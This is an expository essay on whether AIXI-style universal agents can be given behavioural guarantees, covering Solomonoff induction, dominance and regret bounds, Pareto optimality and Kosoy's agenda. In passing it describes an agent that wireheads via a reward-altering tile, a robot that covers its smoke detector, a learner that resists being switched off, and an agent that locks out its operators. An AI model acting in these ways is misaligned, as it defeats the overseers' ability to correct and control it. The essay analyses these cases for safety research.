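# Can AIXI-style universal agents be given behavioural guarantees that do not depend on what they learn?

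## AIXI, its hypotheses and what a guarantee could mean

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that learns about an unknown environment and acts to collect as much reward as possible. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, introduced it in 2000. He combined sequential decision theory, which describes how to act when the probabilities are known, with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, which describes how to assign probabilities when they are not given. No computer can run AIXI, because its definition calls for a sum over infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Researchers use it as a limiting case for reasoning about very capable learning systems. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), treats it as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. A talk abstract in Hutter's online bibliography, *BibTeX of Marcus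 Hutter*, describes AIXI and its variations as "ideally suited" to rigorous work on the safety of superintelligent systems.

AIXI's definition fixes how the agent weighs hypotheses about its environment and how it chooses actions, but the data determine which hypotheses carry the weight after a year of observations. Anyone who wants assurance about the agent's conduct can examine the hypotheses as they gain weight, or try to prove beforehand something that holds regardless of which hypotheses those are. A proof would be preferable if one exists, and how much it could guarantee depends on exactly what the definition contains.

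### Solomonoff's universal mixture

Prediction is the simpler half. Some process emits a string of symbols, and a predictor has to give odds for the next one. A Bayesian predictor begins with a list of hypotheses and gives each a prior weight, which is its share of belief before any data. After each new symbol it raises the weight of the hypotheses that expected the symbol and lowers the weight of those that did not. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis that comes with a software demonstration of such agents, writes the rule as

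$$w_\nu \leftarrow w_\nu \, \frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $\nu$ (nu) is a hypothesis, $w_\nu$ is its current weight and $e$ is the new observation. The hypothesis gave that observation probability $\nu(e)$, and the whole weighted list gave it probability $\xi(e)$ (xi). If a hypothesis gave the observation probability zero, its weight becomes zero and stays zero. A hypothesis that starts with weight zero also keeps it, however well it would have predicted, so a cautious predictor starts every hypothesis on its list with some positive weight.

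Bayes' rule leaves open which hypotheses belong on the list and how much weight each deserves at the start. Solomonoff settled both with computer programs. Fix a universal machine $U$, a computer that can imitate any other computer when it receives a suitable program, and feed it the results of fair coin flips as if they were a program. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program of ten bits is $2^{-10}$, or 1 in 1,024. Some of these random programs will print a string that begins with the data $x$ seen so far. Solomonoff's prior is the probability that this happens:

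$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) = x*} 2^{-|p|}$$

In this formula $p$ is a program and $|p|$ is its length in bits. The sum includes every program whose output on $U$ begins with $x$, and the star stands for any continuation. The sum counts a program only up to the bit at which it has printed $x$, so that padding at the end does not count twice. Each additional bit halves a program's contribution. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis on AIXI and its relatives, connects the formula with two old maxims. The weights reflect Ockham's preference for simple explanations, and the sum reflects Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits.

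The other common form of the prior lists hypotheses in place of single programs, and it is the universal mixture proper:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)} \, \nu(x)$$

Each $\nu$ is now a rule, possibly a random one, that gives a probability to every string. $K(\nu)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that the two forms agree up to a multiplicative constant for sequence prediction, and that authors commonly use them interchangeably. In both forms, the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than one, because a program may stop or run forever without printing another symbol. A probability assignment with this kind of shortfall is called a semimeasure.

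### Two programs and four 1s

Suppose the data so far are 1, 1, 1, 1. A 10-bit program prints 1 for ever, and a 15-bit program prints 1 for the first four steps and 0 after that. (These lengths are illustrative, since real ones depend on the machine.) Their prior weights are $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-15}$. Both programs give the data probability one, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged. The posterior odds, meaning the odds after the data, are $2^{-10}/2^{-15} = 2^5$, or 32 to 1 in favour of the shorter program. If these were the only two candidates, the predictor would expect another 1 at step 5 with probability 32/33, about 97 per cent.

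All of the 32 comes from the prior. The two programs print the same thing for the first four steps, so nothing observed in those steps could have contributed to it. A lay account of the theory, *intuitive explanation of aixi*, describes learning as deleting programs that contradict an observation. Neither of these two programs can be deleted until step 5, when the observation will contradict one of them.

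The switch could also come much later. A program that changes course at step $n$ has to contain the number $n$, which takes at most about $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n$ bits, plus a constant. This is a standard bound that Hutter (2003) lists among the properties of $K$ in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. For a switch at step one million, it gives about 29 bits, plus the constant. Ignoring the constant, the hypothesis that the pattern will break at the millionth step therefore starts with roughly one part in several hundred million of the weight of its simple rival, and it keeps that share through 999,999 observations that seem to confirm the rival. Aslanides uses the example of emeralds that are green now and turn blue after next Tuesday to show that there will always be hypotheses the agent cannot falsify. The agent can test that hypothesis once Tuesday has passed, but it cannot yet test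 similar hypotheses with later dates.

A hypothesis with a three per cent share can still decide what the predictor does. Suppose the predictor must choose, before step 5, between a certain reward of 0.98 and a bet that pays a reward of 1 if the next symbol is 1 and nothing otherwise. The bet is worth 32/33, or about 0.970, on average, so the predictor takes the certain reward. Without the 15-bit program, the bet would have been worth exactly 1, and the predictor would have taken the bet.

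### From predicting to acting

AIXI extends the mixture to an agent whose actions affect what it observes next. At each step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, made up of an observation and a numerical reward $r_t$. The history is the sequence of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that maps each history to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The true environment, written $\mu$ (mu), is the process that produces the percepts.

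A hypothesis in this setting is a program that receives the agent's actions as it runs and prints percepts in reply. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), a paper on a cautious variant of AIXI, obtains such programs by a small change to the universal machine, after which each program reads the actions in order and writes back the percepts. No percept can depend on an action that the agent has yet to take. The mixture keeps its shape:

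$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p,\,a_{1:t}) = e_{1:t}*} 2^{-|p|}$$

The subscript $1{:}t$ means "from step 1 to step $t$". The double bar marks the actions as inputs, which the mixture does not predict.

To rank policies the agent needs a measure of success. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, starting from a history $h$ that has reached step $t$, is the expected discounted sum of future rewards:

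$$V^\pi_\nu(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\; \mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\Big(\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma_k r_k \;\Big|\; h\Big)$$

The factor $\gamma_k$ (gamma) sets how much a reward at step $k$ counts. $\Gamma_t$ is the sum of these factors from step $t$ onward, and dividing by it keeps the value between 0 and 1 when the rewards lie in that range. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all futures that can arise when $\pi$ acts in $\nu$. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value in the mixture $\xi$. Leike derives an identity that makes the role of the hypotheses plain:

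$$V^\pi_\xi(h) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\, V^\pi_\nu(h)$$

The value of a policy in the mixture is the average of its values under each hypothesis $\nu$, with posterior weights $w(\nu \mid h)$. A hypothesis influences the choice of action in proportion to its weight and to how much the actions differ in value under it, as in the bet above.

Written out in full, for an agent that counts all rewards equally up to a final step $m$, the definition is a single line:

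$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \;\cdots\; \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \,(r_t + \cdots + r_m) \sum_{p \,:\, U(p,\,a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}*} 2^{-|p|}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is the combined weight of all programs that, given the corresponding actions, reproduce the real percepts up to now and the imagined ones up to step $m$. The bracket before it adds up the rewards in the imagined part. The sums over $e_t$ to $e_m$ average over what the environment might send back. Each "max" represents the agent choosing the best action at a later step, and "arg max" returns the current action that leads to the highest total.

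The agent learns even though the formula has no explicit learning rule, because programs that disagree with the actual past contribute nothing to the last sum. Genewein and colleagues point out that it also explores, since an action that reduces uncertainty has a high expected reward whenever the information is likely to be useful later, and that it stops exploring once it is sure enough of its surroundings.

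### Why nobody can foresee the hypotheses

A designer can write down AIXI's definition and still be unable to state which programs will dominate its last sum at step one million. Part of the reason is computational. To learn whether a program belongs in the sum, someone must run it and see whether it prints the data. If it has printed nothing so far, it may be slow or it may never print anything, and no general test distinguishes the two cases. Running all programs in parallel gives an estimate of $M(x)$ that only rises, but a posterior weight is a ratio of two such estimates, so it can move either way as slower programs print the data. After any finite amount of computation, the leading hypothesis may still be overtaken by a shorter program that takes longer to print. Leike proves a stronger result for AIXI's actions. No procedure of successive approximation is guaranteed to eventually settle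 on them, although such procedures exist for actions whose value is within any chosen margin of the best.

The size of the class is a separate obstacle that would remain even with unlimited computation. Most work on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action. Under that assumption, the designer knows the form of every hypothesis in advance, and only numbers remain to be learned. AIXI's class contains every program, including the rules of every game, simulations of physics, worlds that contain other learning agents, and any of these with an exception at any moment or in any circumstance that a program can describe. For every computable continuation of the past, some hypothesis with positive weight predicts it.

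Programs that print the same output can work in different ways. One program might count seconds and print the count. Another might simulate a pendulum clock and print the position of the hands. A third might simulate a town with a clock tower and print what the town's record-keeper writes down. All three can print the same million lines. Bayes' rule uses only the output, so the programs' relative weights depend only on their lengths, and the mixture adds those weights. Even a complete record of the mixture's predictions to date would not reveal which mechanism underlies them. The mechanism matters if, for example, the simulated record-keeper falls ill at line 1,000,001, because the programs' outputs may then diverge. For this reason, some researchers think that a person has to inspect how the programs work.

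### What belongs to the specification

If no one can foresee the hypotheses, a proof has to start from what the designer controls. This is the specification, which consists of everything the designer writes down.

| Part of the specification | In the formula | What the designer settles |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and percepts | $a_t$, $e_t$ | The finite sets of possible outputs and inputs |
| Prior | $U$, and through it $2^{-\lvert p\rvert}$ | The universal machine, and whether the class holds all programs or fewer |
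| Reward or utility | $r_t$ | The signal or function that the agent maximises, with its scale and zero point |
| Discounting | $m$ or $\gamma_k$ | How much later rewards count |
| Decision rule | $\arg\max$ | How values turn into actions, including ties and any occasion on which someone else decides |

The universal machine is the easiest item to overlook. Infinitely many machines qualify, each assigning its own lengths to programs, and the one-line definition doesn't specify which one $U$ is. Leike remarks that the definition of AIXI is therefore not unique. In 2003, Hutter thought that the agent depended only slightly on the machine and called the horizon the one nontrivial choice. But in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), he and Leike concluded that AIXI is "a relative theory, dependent on the choice of the UTM" (universal Turing machine). Anyone who claims to have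 proved a result about AIXI should therefore state whether it holds for every universal machine or only for a suitable one.

Shifting all of AIXI's rewards up or down by the same amount can change what the agent does. Leike notes that such a shift leaves the best policy unchanged if the environment is a proper probability measure. The programs in AIXI's class need not define one, because they can stop producing percepts. A future without percepts adds nothing to the total reward, so it is the worst possible result when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best when they lie between −1 and 0. The reward also need not come from outside the agent. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) widens AIXI's definition to admit utility functions that assign a number to each possible history of interaction, so the designer can write the goal into the agent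 directly.

The specification does not include the true environment, the data, the posterior weights or the hardware. A guarantee from the specification is a theorem about behaviour that holds for a stated class of environments, whichever hypotheses gain weight. It may rest on assumptions, most commonly realizability, which means that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Leike calls this assumption weak for a class as large as all computable environments, and notes that nothing in current physical theory suggests the universe is incomputable.

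### Four things a guarantee might cover

The term "behaviour" is still too vague. A warehouse robot might have cameras, a smoke detector and a reward for each parcel it delivers. Its designer could hope for theorems about four different things.

The robot's predictions could be accurate in the sense that its probabilities for the next percept approach the true ones as the history grows. Convergence theorems of this kind exist, but they are on-policy, meaning they cover only the histories that the agent's own actions produce. If the robot never enters the cold store, its beliefs about it can stay wrong forever without causing a failed prediction.

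The robot could also obtain high value, meaning that $V^\pi_\mu$, what it achieves in the true environment, comes close to $V^*_\mu$, the best that any policy could achieve from the same point. Accuracy does not guarantee this. Leike observes that another policy may be far better than the one the agent follows, but the agent underrates it, never tries it and so never finds out. The robot could know exactly what its poor route through the warehouse is worth and still never discover a better one.

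A designer worried about accidents may care less about parcels than about a particular event, such as the smoke alarm sounding. An event is a set of histories, and a theorem about it bounds the probability that the actual history is in the set. High value gives no such bound, because a nearly optimal robot may set off the alarm every day if doing so loses little reward. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* describes a mechanism aimed at events. Its agent cannot rule out that something that has never happened would bring the lowest possible reward from then on. When the value the agent expects falls below a threshold, control passes to a mentor, a trusted human or program that can act in the agent's place.

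An alarm in the percepts is different from a fire in the building. A robot that covers the detector with a parcel prevents the alarm but not the fire. People who ask whether a machine is safe are usually asking about outcomes in the world, but theorems about AIXI cover only histories. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Cole Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes the original AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, meaning that it believes it interacts with its environment from outside, with a policy that nothing in the environment can overwrite. In reality, a fire can destroy the robot's computer. To draw a conclusion about the warehouse from a theorem about histories, we must also assume that the sensors report faithfully and that the hardware keeps running the policy. Engineers may be able to support those assumptions, but they are not part of the specification.

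Aslanides built a small example in which an agent achieves high value without producing the intended outcome. The agent searched a grid for a tile that dispenses reward. He added a blue tile that alters the agent on entry, so that every later percept carries the maximum reward. The agent explored normally until the blue tile came within its planning horizon of six steps, then abandoned the search and went straight to it. From then on, it perceived maximum reward while doing nothing useful.

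### What "for every environment in the class" adds

AIXI's best-known merit is its average performance. According to Genewein and colleagues, no other agent achieves a higher expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, but this does not make AIXI the best agent in each of them. Suppose there are two environments, with weights 0.99 and 0.01. An agent that obtains a value of 1 in the first and 0 in the second averages 0.99, which may well be the highest possible average, but it is useless in the second. Hutter hoped for a stronger result in his 2003 exposition, where he states that he expects AIXI to be universally optimal and labels the sentence a claim.

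A theorem that holds "for every environment in the class" does not average over environments, so it holds in the second environment too. Such a guarantee does not depend on the content of the hypotheses, because its conclusion holds whichever environment in the class generates the data and however those data change the posterior. Aslanides defines a policy as asymptotically optimal if, for every $\mu$ in the class, the gap between $V^*_\mu$ and $V^\pi_\mu$ shrinks to zero with probability one. AIXI itself does not meet this standard.

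The guarantee must hold even in the least favourable environment of a very large class. Some environments contain traps, situations from which no later action can recover the lost value. Aslanides notes that once an agent has fallen into a trap, every policy counts as asymptotically optimal, because none can do better from there. A definition that measures the gap between the agent and the best policy only from the present history onward ignores the value lost by entering the trap. In a guarantee of the form "for every environment there is a time after which the agent does well", the order of the words allows the time to differ between environments. That time usually depends on the complexity of the true environment or on $w_\mu$, its prior weight. Nobody knows these numbers in advance, so the designer cannot use such a theorem to work out when the robot can be trusted.

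### Five views

Researchers and critics hold five main views on how much of this a specification can deliver. The first is that learning theorems make the content of the hypotheses irrelevant, since convergence holds whichever programs the agent gives weight to. Vanessa Kosoy's research programme, described in *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, also looks to mathematical theory for the foundations of AI alignment. The second is that the prior decides how the agent behaves. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the warning that AIXI never converges to optimal action under a badly chosen universal prior. A third group holds that failure is easier to predict from the objective than safety, because reward maximisation alone explains why an agent would go for the blue tile. The essay series *AIXI Agent foundations* argues more generally for making the informally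 stated limitations of AIXI rigorous. A fourth group believes that built-in caution and a trusted mentor do give a guarantee. AIXI Labs, a research group that builds on Michael Cohen's work on conservative versions of AIXI, wants to put such designs into practice. The fifth view is that someone must be able to read the hypotheses, because two programs with the same record can differ in what they will print next.

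## The view that learning theorems make the content of hypotheses irrelevant

Solomonoff, Hutter and Kosoy have each defended a version of the claim that we don't need to know which hypothesis has the most weight in the mixture. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the total error of his predictor stays below a fixed limit. Hutter extended the proof to agents and looked for similar theorems about reward. Kosoy wants to define what a safe learner must achieve, then prove consequences for every algorithm that achieves it. All three approaches rely on bounding a sum without examining its individual terms.

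### The dominance bound

The universal mixture is a weighted sum, and under realizability one of its terms belongs to the true environment $\mu$. No term is negative, so dropping all the others can only make the sum smaller:

$$\xi(e_{1:n} \,\|\, a_{1:n}) \;\ge\; w_\mu \, \mu(e_{1:n} \,\|\, a_{1:n})$$

Leike calls this property dominance. It holds for every history, and $w_\mu$ is the same number at step ten and at step ten million.

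In a deterministic environment, for example, $\mu$ gives probability one to the percepts that occur, so the mixture gives the whole sequence a probability of at least $w_\mu$. That probability is a product, with one factor for each percept. Whenever the mixture gives the true next percept a probability of one half or less, the product falls by at least half. If $w_\mu = 2^{-100}$, this can happen at most 100 times, however long the agent runs.

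A random environment calls for a finer measure of error. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for the prediction at step $k$, after history $h$ and action $a_k$, is

$$d_k = \sum_{e_k} \mu(e_k \mid h, a_k)\, \ln \frac{\mu(e_k \mid h, a_k)}{\xi(e_k \mid h, a_k)}$$

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. Its unit, the nat, is about 1.44 bits.

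To bound the total, rearrange the dominance inequality so that $\mu/\xi \le 1/w_\mu$, and take logarithms. The logarithm of the ratio for a whole sequence is therefore at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. The probability of a sequence is the product of its one-step probabilities, so this logarithm is also the sum of the one-step logarithms. Averaging over the sequences that $\mu$ produces turns each of them into an expected $d_k$:

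$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{n} d_k\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\ln \frac{\mu(e_{1:n} \,\|\, a_{1:n})}{\xi(e_{1:n} \,\|\, a_{1:n})}\Big] \le \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

The right-hand side does not contain $n$, so the bound holds over an infinite future. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) gives a line-by-line proof for an acting agent, measuring error by squared differences. Its bound for AIXI is $K(\mu)\ln 2$, which holds for every fixed sequence of actions. If a policy chooses the actions in response to percepts, its probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio and cancel. Hutter calls the actions "pure spectators" in this argument.

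Sometimes the error equals the limit exactly. In the example of the four 1s, the two programs have weights 32/33 and 1/33. If the environment switches to 0 at step 5, the mixture makes no error for the first four steps, then gives the true symbol a probability of 1/33. The error at that step is $\ln 33$, or about 3.5 nats, which is the limit $\ln(1/w_\mu)$.

### What the limit permits

For $w_\mu = 2^{-100}$ the limit is $100 \ln 2$, or 69.3 nats. We can convert this into a limit on prediction errors by measuring each error as a total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasts give to the same event. (If the mixture's probabilities add up to less than one, the remainder counts as the event that no further percept arrives.) By Pinsker's inequality, a total variation of $\delta$ requires a divergence of at least $2\delta^2$, so each step with an error of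 0.1 or more uses up at least 0.02 nats. The expected number of such steps is therefore at most $69.3/0.02$, or about 3,470.

| Error in one prediction (total variation) | Least divergence, in nats | Greatest expected number of such steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 0.5 | 139 |
| 0.1 or more | 0.02 | 3,470 |
| 0.01 or more | 0.0002 | 347,000 |

A hundred bits is a generous assumption. If the shortest program for the environment were one megabyte, or eight million bits, the bound would be about 5.5 million nats, and the expected number of errors of 0.1 or more could reach 277 million. At one step per second, that is almost nine years of poor predictions. However, the bound grows only in proportion to the program's length.

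No other hypothesis appears in the calculation. Suppose the leading program simulates a town clock and its record-keeper, and the record-keeper falls ill at line 1,000,001. If the mixture gives the actual line a probability of one in ten, the error is $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats. In a deterministic environment with $w_\mu = 2^{-100}$, failures this large can happen at most 30 times, whatever their causes. Someone who had read every program might have foreseen a particular failure, but the limit can be calculated without reading them.

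For a predictor whose choices leave the data unaffected, accuracy also brings good decisions. Let each decision produce a loss between 0 and 1, and let $L_\mu$ be the total expected loss of someone who knows $\mu$. Hutter shows that the universal predictor's extra loss is at most

$$2K(\mu)\ln 2 + 2\sqrt{L_\mu\, K(\mu)\ln 2}$$

With $K(\mu) = 100$, the extra loss is at most 139 if the informed predictor loses nothing and at most about 1,804 if it loses 10,000. As the informed predictor's loss grows, the extra loss shrinks toward zero as a share of the total. Hutter concluded that sequence prediction has a universal solution if computing time is ignored.

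The theorem also covers some failures of realizability. Veness and colleagues prove that the total error is at most $\ln(1/w_\rho)$ plus the divergence of $\rho$ from the truth, where $\rho$ is the hypothesis that minimizes this sum. If the best available hypothesis has weight $2^{-50}$ and is off by 0.001 nats at every step, the total after a million steps is at most 1,035 nats, which permits errors of 0.1 or more in about 5 per cent of the steps. The permitted percentage never falls to zero, because the hypothesis keeps making its small error. But if the mixture predicts badly for long, the class contained no good model. Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning with incomplete hypotheses, relaxes realizability further.

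### Learning the value of one's own policy

An agent's plans depend on more than the next percept. Leike distinguishes accurate forecasts of the next symbol from merging, in which beliefs about the entire future become accurate. A forecaster might, on day $t$, give a probability of $1/t$ to a permanent power failure the next day. If no failure ever comes, the daily forecasts get closer to the truth. But these probabilities add up without limit, so the forecaster remains certain that the power will eventually fail.

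Dominance rules out this mistake. The probability that the forecaster gives to a failure-free record shrinks toward zero as the days go by, whereas the mixture has to give the true record at least $w_\mu$ for ever. Merging follows from dominance, and Leike derives on-policy value convergence from merging. In symbols, with probability one,

$$V^\pi_\xi(h) - V^\pi_\mu(h) \to 0$$

as the history $h$ grows under the policy $\pi$. The reason is that a value is the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, so two values cannot differ by more than the total variation between the two forecasts of the future. The result requires a true environment in the class, bounded rewards, and a history that $\pi$ itself produces.

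That last condition limits its use. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors at every step. Door A gives a reward of 0.5 each time. The agent has two hypotheses about door B. The first, which is true and has weight 0.4, is that door B gives a reward of 1 each time. The second, with weight 0.6, is that opening door B even once ends all rewards permanently. The agent values door B at 0.4 and door A at 0.5, so it opens door A. Both hypotheses predict the same reward from door A, so their weights never change. The agent predicts every percept perfectly and its estimate of its policy's value is exact, but it gets half the reward it could.

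Hutter identified this gap in 2003. AIXI's actions approach those of an agent that knows $\mu$ only if AIXI's predictions converge for the actions it doesn't take as well as for those it does. He defined a class of "uniform" environments in which the errors about untaken actions shrink along with the errors about taken ones, and acknowledged that some relevant environments lie outside this class.

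### Pareto optimality and self-optimizing policies

Hutter therefore sought theorems about value that did not depend on prediction. A policy is Pareto optimal if no rival obtains at least as much value in every environment of the class and more in at least one. Hutter proves in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that the policy with the highest value in the mixture is always Pareto optimal. The proof assumes only that every environment has positive weight in the mixture. If a rival did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, its weighted sum of values would exceed the agent's, which contradicts the definition of the agent's policy.

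Pareto optimality also guarantees little. Leike showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Under Hutter's stronger version, a rival policy can gain in one environment only if it loses in others, in proportion to the environments' weights. Suppose a simple environment has weight $2^{-10}$ and a complex one $2^{-30}$, with values between 0 and 1 in each. A rival that gives up one millionth in the simple environment can gain the entire range in the complex one, because the ratio of the weights is about a million.

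Hutter's other theorem concerns self-optimizing policies, whose average reward approaches the best possible in every environment of the class. He shows that if any policy $\tilde\pi$ has this property, the mixture's policy $\pi_\xi$ has it too. Suppose $\tilde\pi$ falls short of the optimum by at most $\Delta$ in every environment $\nu$. Then

$$w_\mu\big(V^*_\mu - V^{\pi_\xi}_\mu\big) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\big(V^*_\nu - V^{\pi_\xi}_\nu\big) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\big(V^*_\nu - V^{\tilde\pi}_\nu\big) \;\le\; \Delta$$

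The first step adds nonnegative terms. The second holds because $\pi_\xi$ has the highest weighted average value, and the third because the weights sum to at most one. Dividing by $w_\mu$ shows that $\pi_\xi$ falls short by at most $\Delta/w_\mu$.

This argument also does not depend on which hypotheses gain weight, but its bound is much looser. For a weight of $2^{-100}$, the prediction bound contains $\ln(1/w_\mu)$, which is 69.3, while the value bound contains $1/w_\mu$ itself, which is about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$.

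An example in Hutter's exposition shows that a factor of this size can reflect a real difficulty. Only one of many possible actions earns a reward, and the agent can't tell in advance which one, as with the code of a lock. If there are $2^{100}$ codes, any agent may have to try almost all of them. During the search it can predict "no reward" with near-perfect accuracy while earning nothing. Hutter concludes that no useful value bound can depend on $K(\mu)$ alone. He adds that the remaining complexity may be small if the history contains enough information about the environment. For example, an agent that has already found the code written down doesn't have to search for it.

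The self-optimizing theorem requires that the class of environments admit a self-optimizing policy, and some small classes do not. Hutter describes a pair of environments in which the first action leads either to heaven, where every later step gives a reward of 1, or to hell, where no later step gives any reward. Action 0 leads to heaven in one environment, and action 1 does in the other. The two environments cannot be told apart before the first action, so any policy goes to hell in one of them. The class of all computable environments contains both, so the theorem does not apply to AIXI over its full class.

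It does apply to Markov decision processes that are ergodic, meaning that some policy visits every situation again and again. Hutter sketches a policy for them that acts at random for about $m^{2/3}$ of $m$ steps, estimates how the environment responds, then follows the best policy for the estimate. In a million steps, the random phase lasts about 10,000 steps, or 1 per cent of the total, and the error of the estimates is also of the order of 1 per cent. For a finite class, he obtains convergence at a rate of $m^{-1/3}$ or better. With all other constants set to one and $w_\mu = 2^{-100}$, the theorem would guarantee an average shortfall below 0.1 only after about $2 \times 10^{93}$ steps, though the agent may do far better.

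The ratio of successive discount factors must also approach one, so that the agent looks further ahead as it ages. A discount factor of $1/k^2$ at step $k$ meets this condition. The common geometric discount, which multiplies rewards by a fixed fraction for each step of delay, does not, and an agent that uses it may never find exploration worthwhile. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) wrote that convergence results for agents were much weaker than those for prediction, and that "victory cannot be claimed yet".

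### A bound for every sequence

The theorems discussed so far average over data from a true environment. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, September 2026) gives a prediction bound that holds for every individual data sequence, including one chosen by an adversary, so the bound needs no realizability assumption.

A predictor's log loss on data $x$ is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to $x$, so a predictor that gives the next bit a probability of one half loses one bit. If a mixture contains an expert predictor with weight $w_i$, then on every sequence it loses at most $\log(1/w_i)$ more than that expert. The argument starts from this property, called dominance, which holds before any averaging. The paper then examines how much an expert can gain from what its own code contains.

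They equip the universal machine with an oracle $q$, a store of background information that programs can read, such as a snapshot of the Web. $M^q$ is Solomonoff's predictor on this machine. For any rival whose code is $p$, they prove

$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \;\le\; MI^q(p:x) + c$$

Here $L$ is the log loss, $\mu_p$ is the rival predictor that $p$ defines, and $c$ depends only on the reference machine. The slack term $MI^q(p:x)$ is the algorithmic mutual information between the rival's code and the data:

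$$MI^q(p:x) = \log \frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)}$$

$M^{p,q}$ is the universal predictor with access to both $p$ and $q$. The slack measures how many bits less surprising the data become once one has read the rival's code. If that code includes the results of 1,000 future matches, each as unpredictable as a coin flip, the rival can beat $M^q$ by about 1,000 bits on those results. Irrelevant random digits make the code longer but give the rival no advantage. A bound based on program length would miss this difference, because it would let the slack grow with every random digit.

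The paper also proves that a short program cannot, on average, generate code with much information about the data unless that information was already available. It argues that, for this reason, no realistic predictor can do much better than $M^q$. This guarantee is relative. If an adversary always supplies the bit that $M^q$ considers less likely, $M^q$ loses at least one bit per step forever. The theorem allows this, and implies only that any accessible rival would also lose about a bit per step on the same data.

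Ebtekar and colleagues accept that learning needs a prior. Their example is an unknown function from the integers 0 to 18 to the same set. Three observations, $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$, leave $19^{16}$ possible functions, and each of the 19 possible values of $f(0)$ occurs in equally many of them. Experience with earlier problems does not help, since the same count applies to sequences of problems. Any preference for $f(x)=x$ therefore has to come from outside the data. They favour programs that are short given the information already available, a preference they consider easier to justify than one based on an absolute idea of simplicity.

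The theorem does not extend directly to policies. Two predictors' losses can be compared on the same sequence, but two policies that choose different actions receive different percepts, so there is no common sequence on which to compare them. For an agent such as AIXI, the bound can cover forecasts of the percepts that followed its actual actions, but not forecasts of what it would have seen if it had opened the door in the earlier example.

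### Kosoy's proofs from requirements

Kosoy separates two tasks that AI safety researchers often treat together. One is to state a requirement, such as a bound on regret, and prove that every algorithm that meets it behaves safely. The other is to find an efficient algorithm and prove that it meets the requirement. The proof of safety uses only the requirement, so the algorithm may be a neural network whose inner workings nobody understands.

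On this approach the designer need not foresee the hypotheses, just as a mathematician can prove a theorem about all whole numbers without picturing each one. Kosoy also points to AlphaGo, the program that defeated leading Go players, whose programmers did not need to anticipate all the patterns it discovered and could not have done so. Nor does an algorithm need to store its hypotheses as a list, since it might reach them by adding detail to coarser ones. Kosoy accepts that no algorithm can learn everything. The aim is therefore to describe mathematically the space of hypotheses that powerful learners handle well, and to prove bounds on their performance. Kosoy thinks human brains and deep learning are evidence that such learners exist and that what they can learn probably has a simple description.

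Sceptics doubt that the tasks can be separated so cleanly. A learner that invents new concepts may have to plan its own learning, including what to attend to, which experiments to run and how to get more time. Such a process might resist being switched off before it had learned anything about the official objective. Proving that it performs well would then require proving that its internal goals match the objective, which would already solve the safety problem. Kosoy replies that a proof about the internal goals would itself be a kind of performance guarantee, so the objection is circular.

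The dispute is about whether anyone can find an algorithm that satisfies the requirement. The objection doesn't affect the argument that such an algorithm would be safe. Neither AlphaGo nor the brain has a proven performance guarantee, so their success supports the hope for such proofs but doesn't provide one. The objection has less force against AIXI itself, because AIXI is defined by exact maximisation over the mixture and has no separate learning process that might have goals of its own. A computable approximation would have such a process.

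### From performance to safety

A bound on regret can imply a bound on the probability of an accident. Suppose an agent's total expected value, from its first step onward, falls short of the best policy's by at most $R$. Suppose also that a certain event, such as locking out its operators, always leaves the agent at least $C$ short of the best expected value it could have achieved from there. The event's probability is then at most $R/C$, whichever hypotheses the agent used. With $R = 5$ and $C = 1{,}000$, this bound is 0.5 per cent.

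The guarantee depends on $R$ being small and $C$ being large. The objective determines $C$. If locking out the operators increases the agent's reward, as the blue tile did for Aslanides's agent, the same regret bound makes the event more likely. $R$ comes from the learning theorem, and the value theorems give a small $R$ only under conditions that exclude the accidents in question. In an ergodic environment, a suitable policy can return from every situation, so the self-optimizing theorem is most useful where a designer has least reason to worry about permanent harm. Kosoy's delegative learning is an attempt to obtain regret bounds in environments with traps by letting the learner leave dangerous choices to an adviser.

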